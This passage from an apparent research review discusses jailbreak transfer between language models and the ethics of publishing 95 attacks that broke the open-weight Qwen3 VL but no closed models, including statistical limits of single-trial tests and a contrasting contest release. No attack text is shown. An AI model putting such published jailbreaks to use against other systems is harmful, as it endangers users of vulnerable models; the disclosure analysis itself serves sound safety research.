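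Even if none of these explanations holds, the shared failures don't identify the cause. Researchers would have to change the suspected cause and see whether the overlap changes, much as Angell and colleagues raised transfer by training one model on another's harmless answers. To test instruction training, for example, they could train copies of one base model on different sets of instructions. They would need several copies for each set, because Chang and colleagues found that chance differences in training also change which jailbreaks work.

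### Releasing attacks that broke no closed model

Transfer results can also influence which attacks researchers publish. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. They sent each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the full data to the British and American governments' AI institutes.

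Each of the 95 attacks failed when the researchers tried it unchanged on the closed models. This is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail again, because the researchers ran each one only once per model and then chose those that had failed. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time, so some of the 95 may occasionally work on a closed model.

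The test also doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the published texts, or closed models released later. It leaves out the people most obviously at risk, those who use Qwen3 VL or other open-weight models. The attacks are known to work on Qwen3 VL, and its developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

Uchibeke, by contrast, published the contest attacks whether or not they had worked, but withheld the software used to run them against the live agent. We can't judge either decision from transfer rates alone, because the harm from publishing also depends on what the attacks make an agent do, how many people use the vulnerable models, and how easily attackers could have found something similar. Anyone can download Qwen3 VL and search for attacks on it directly, so the 95 examples may save a skilled attacker little work, but they could still help someone who wouldn't have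 found any alone.
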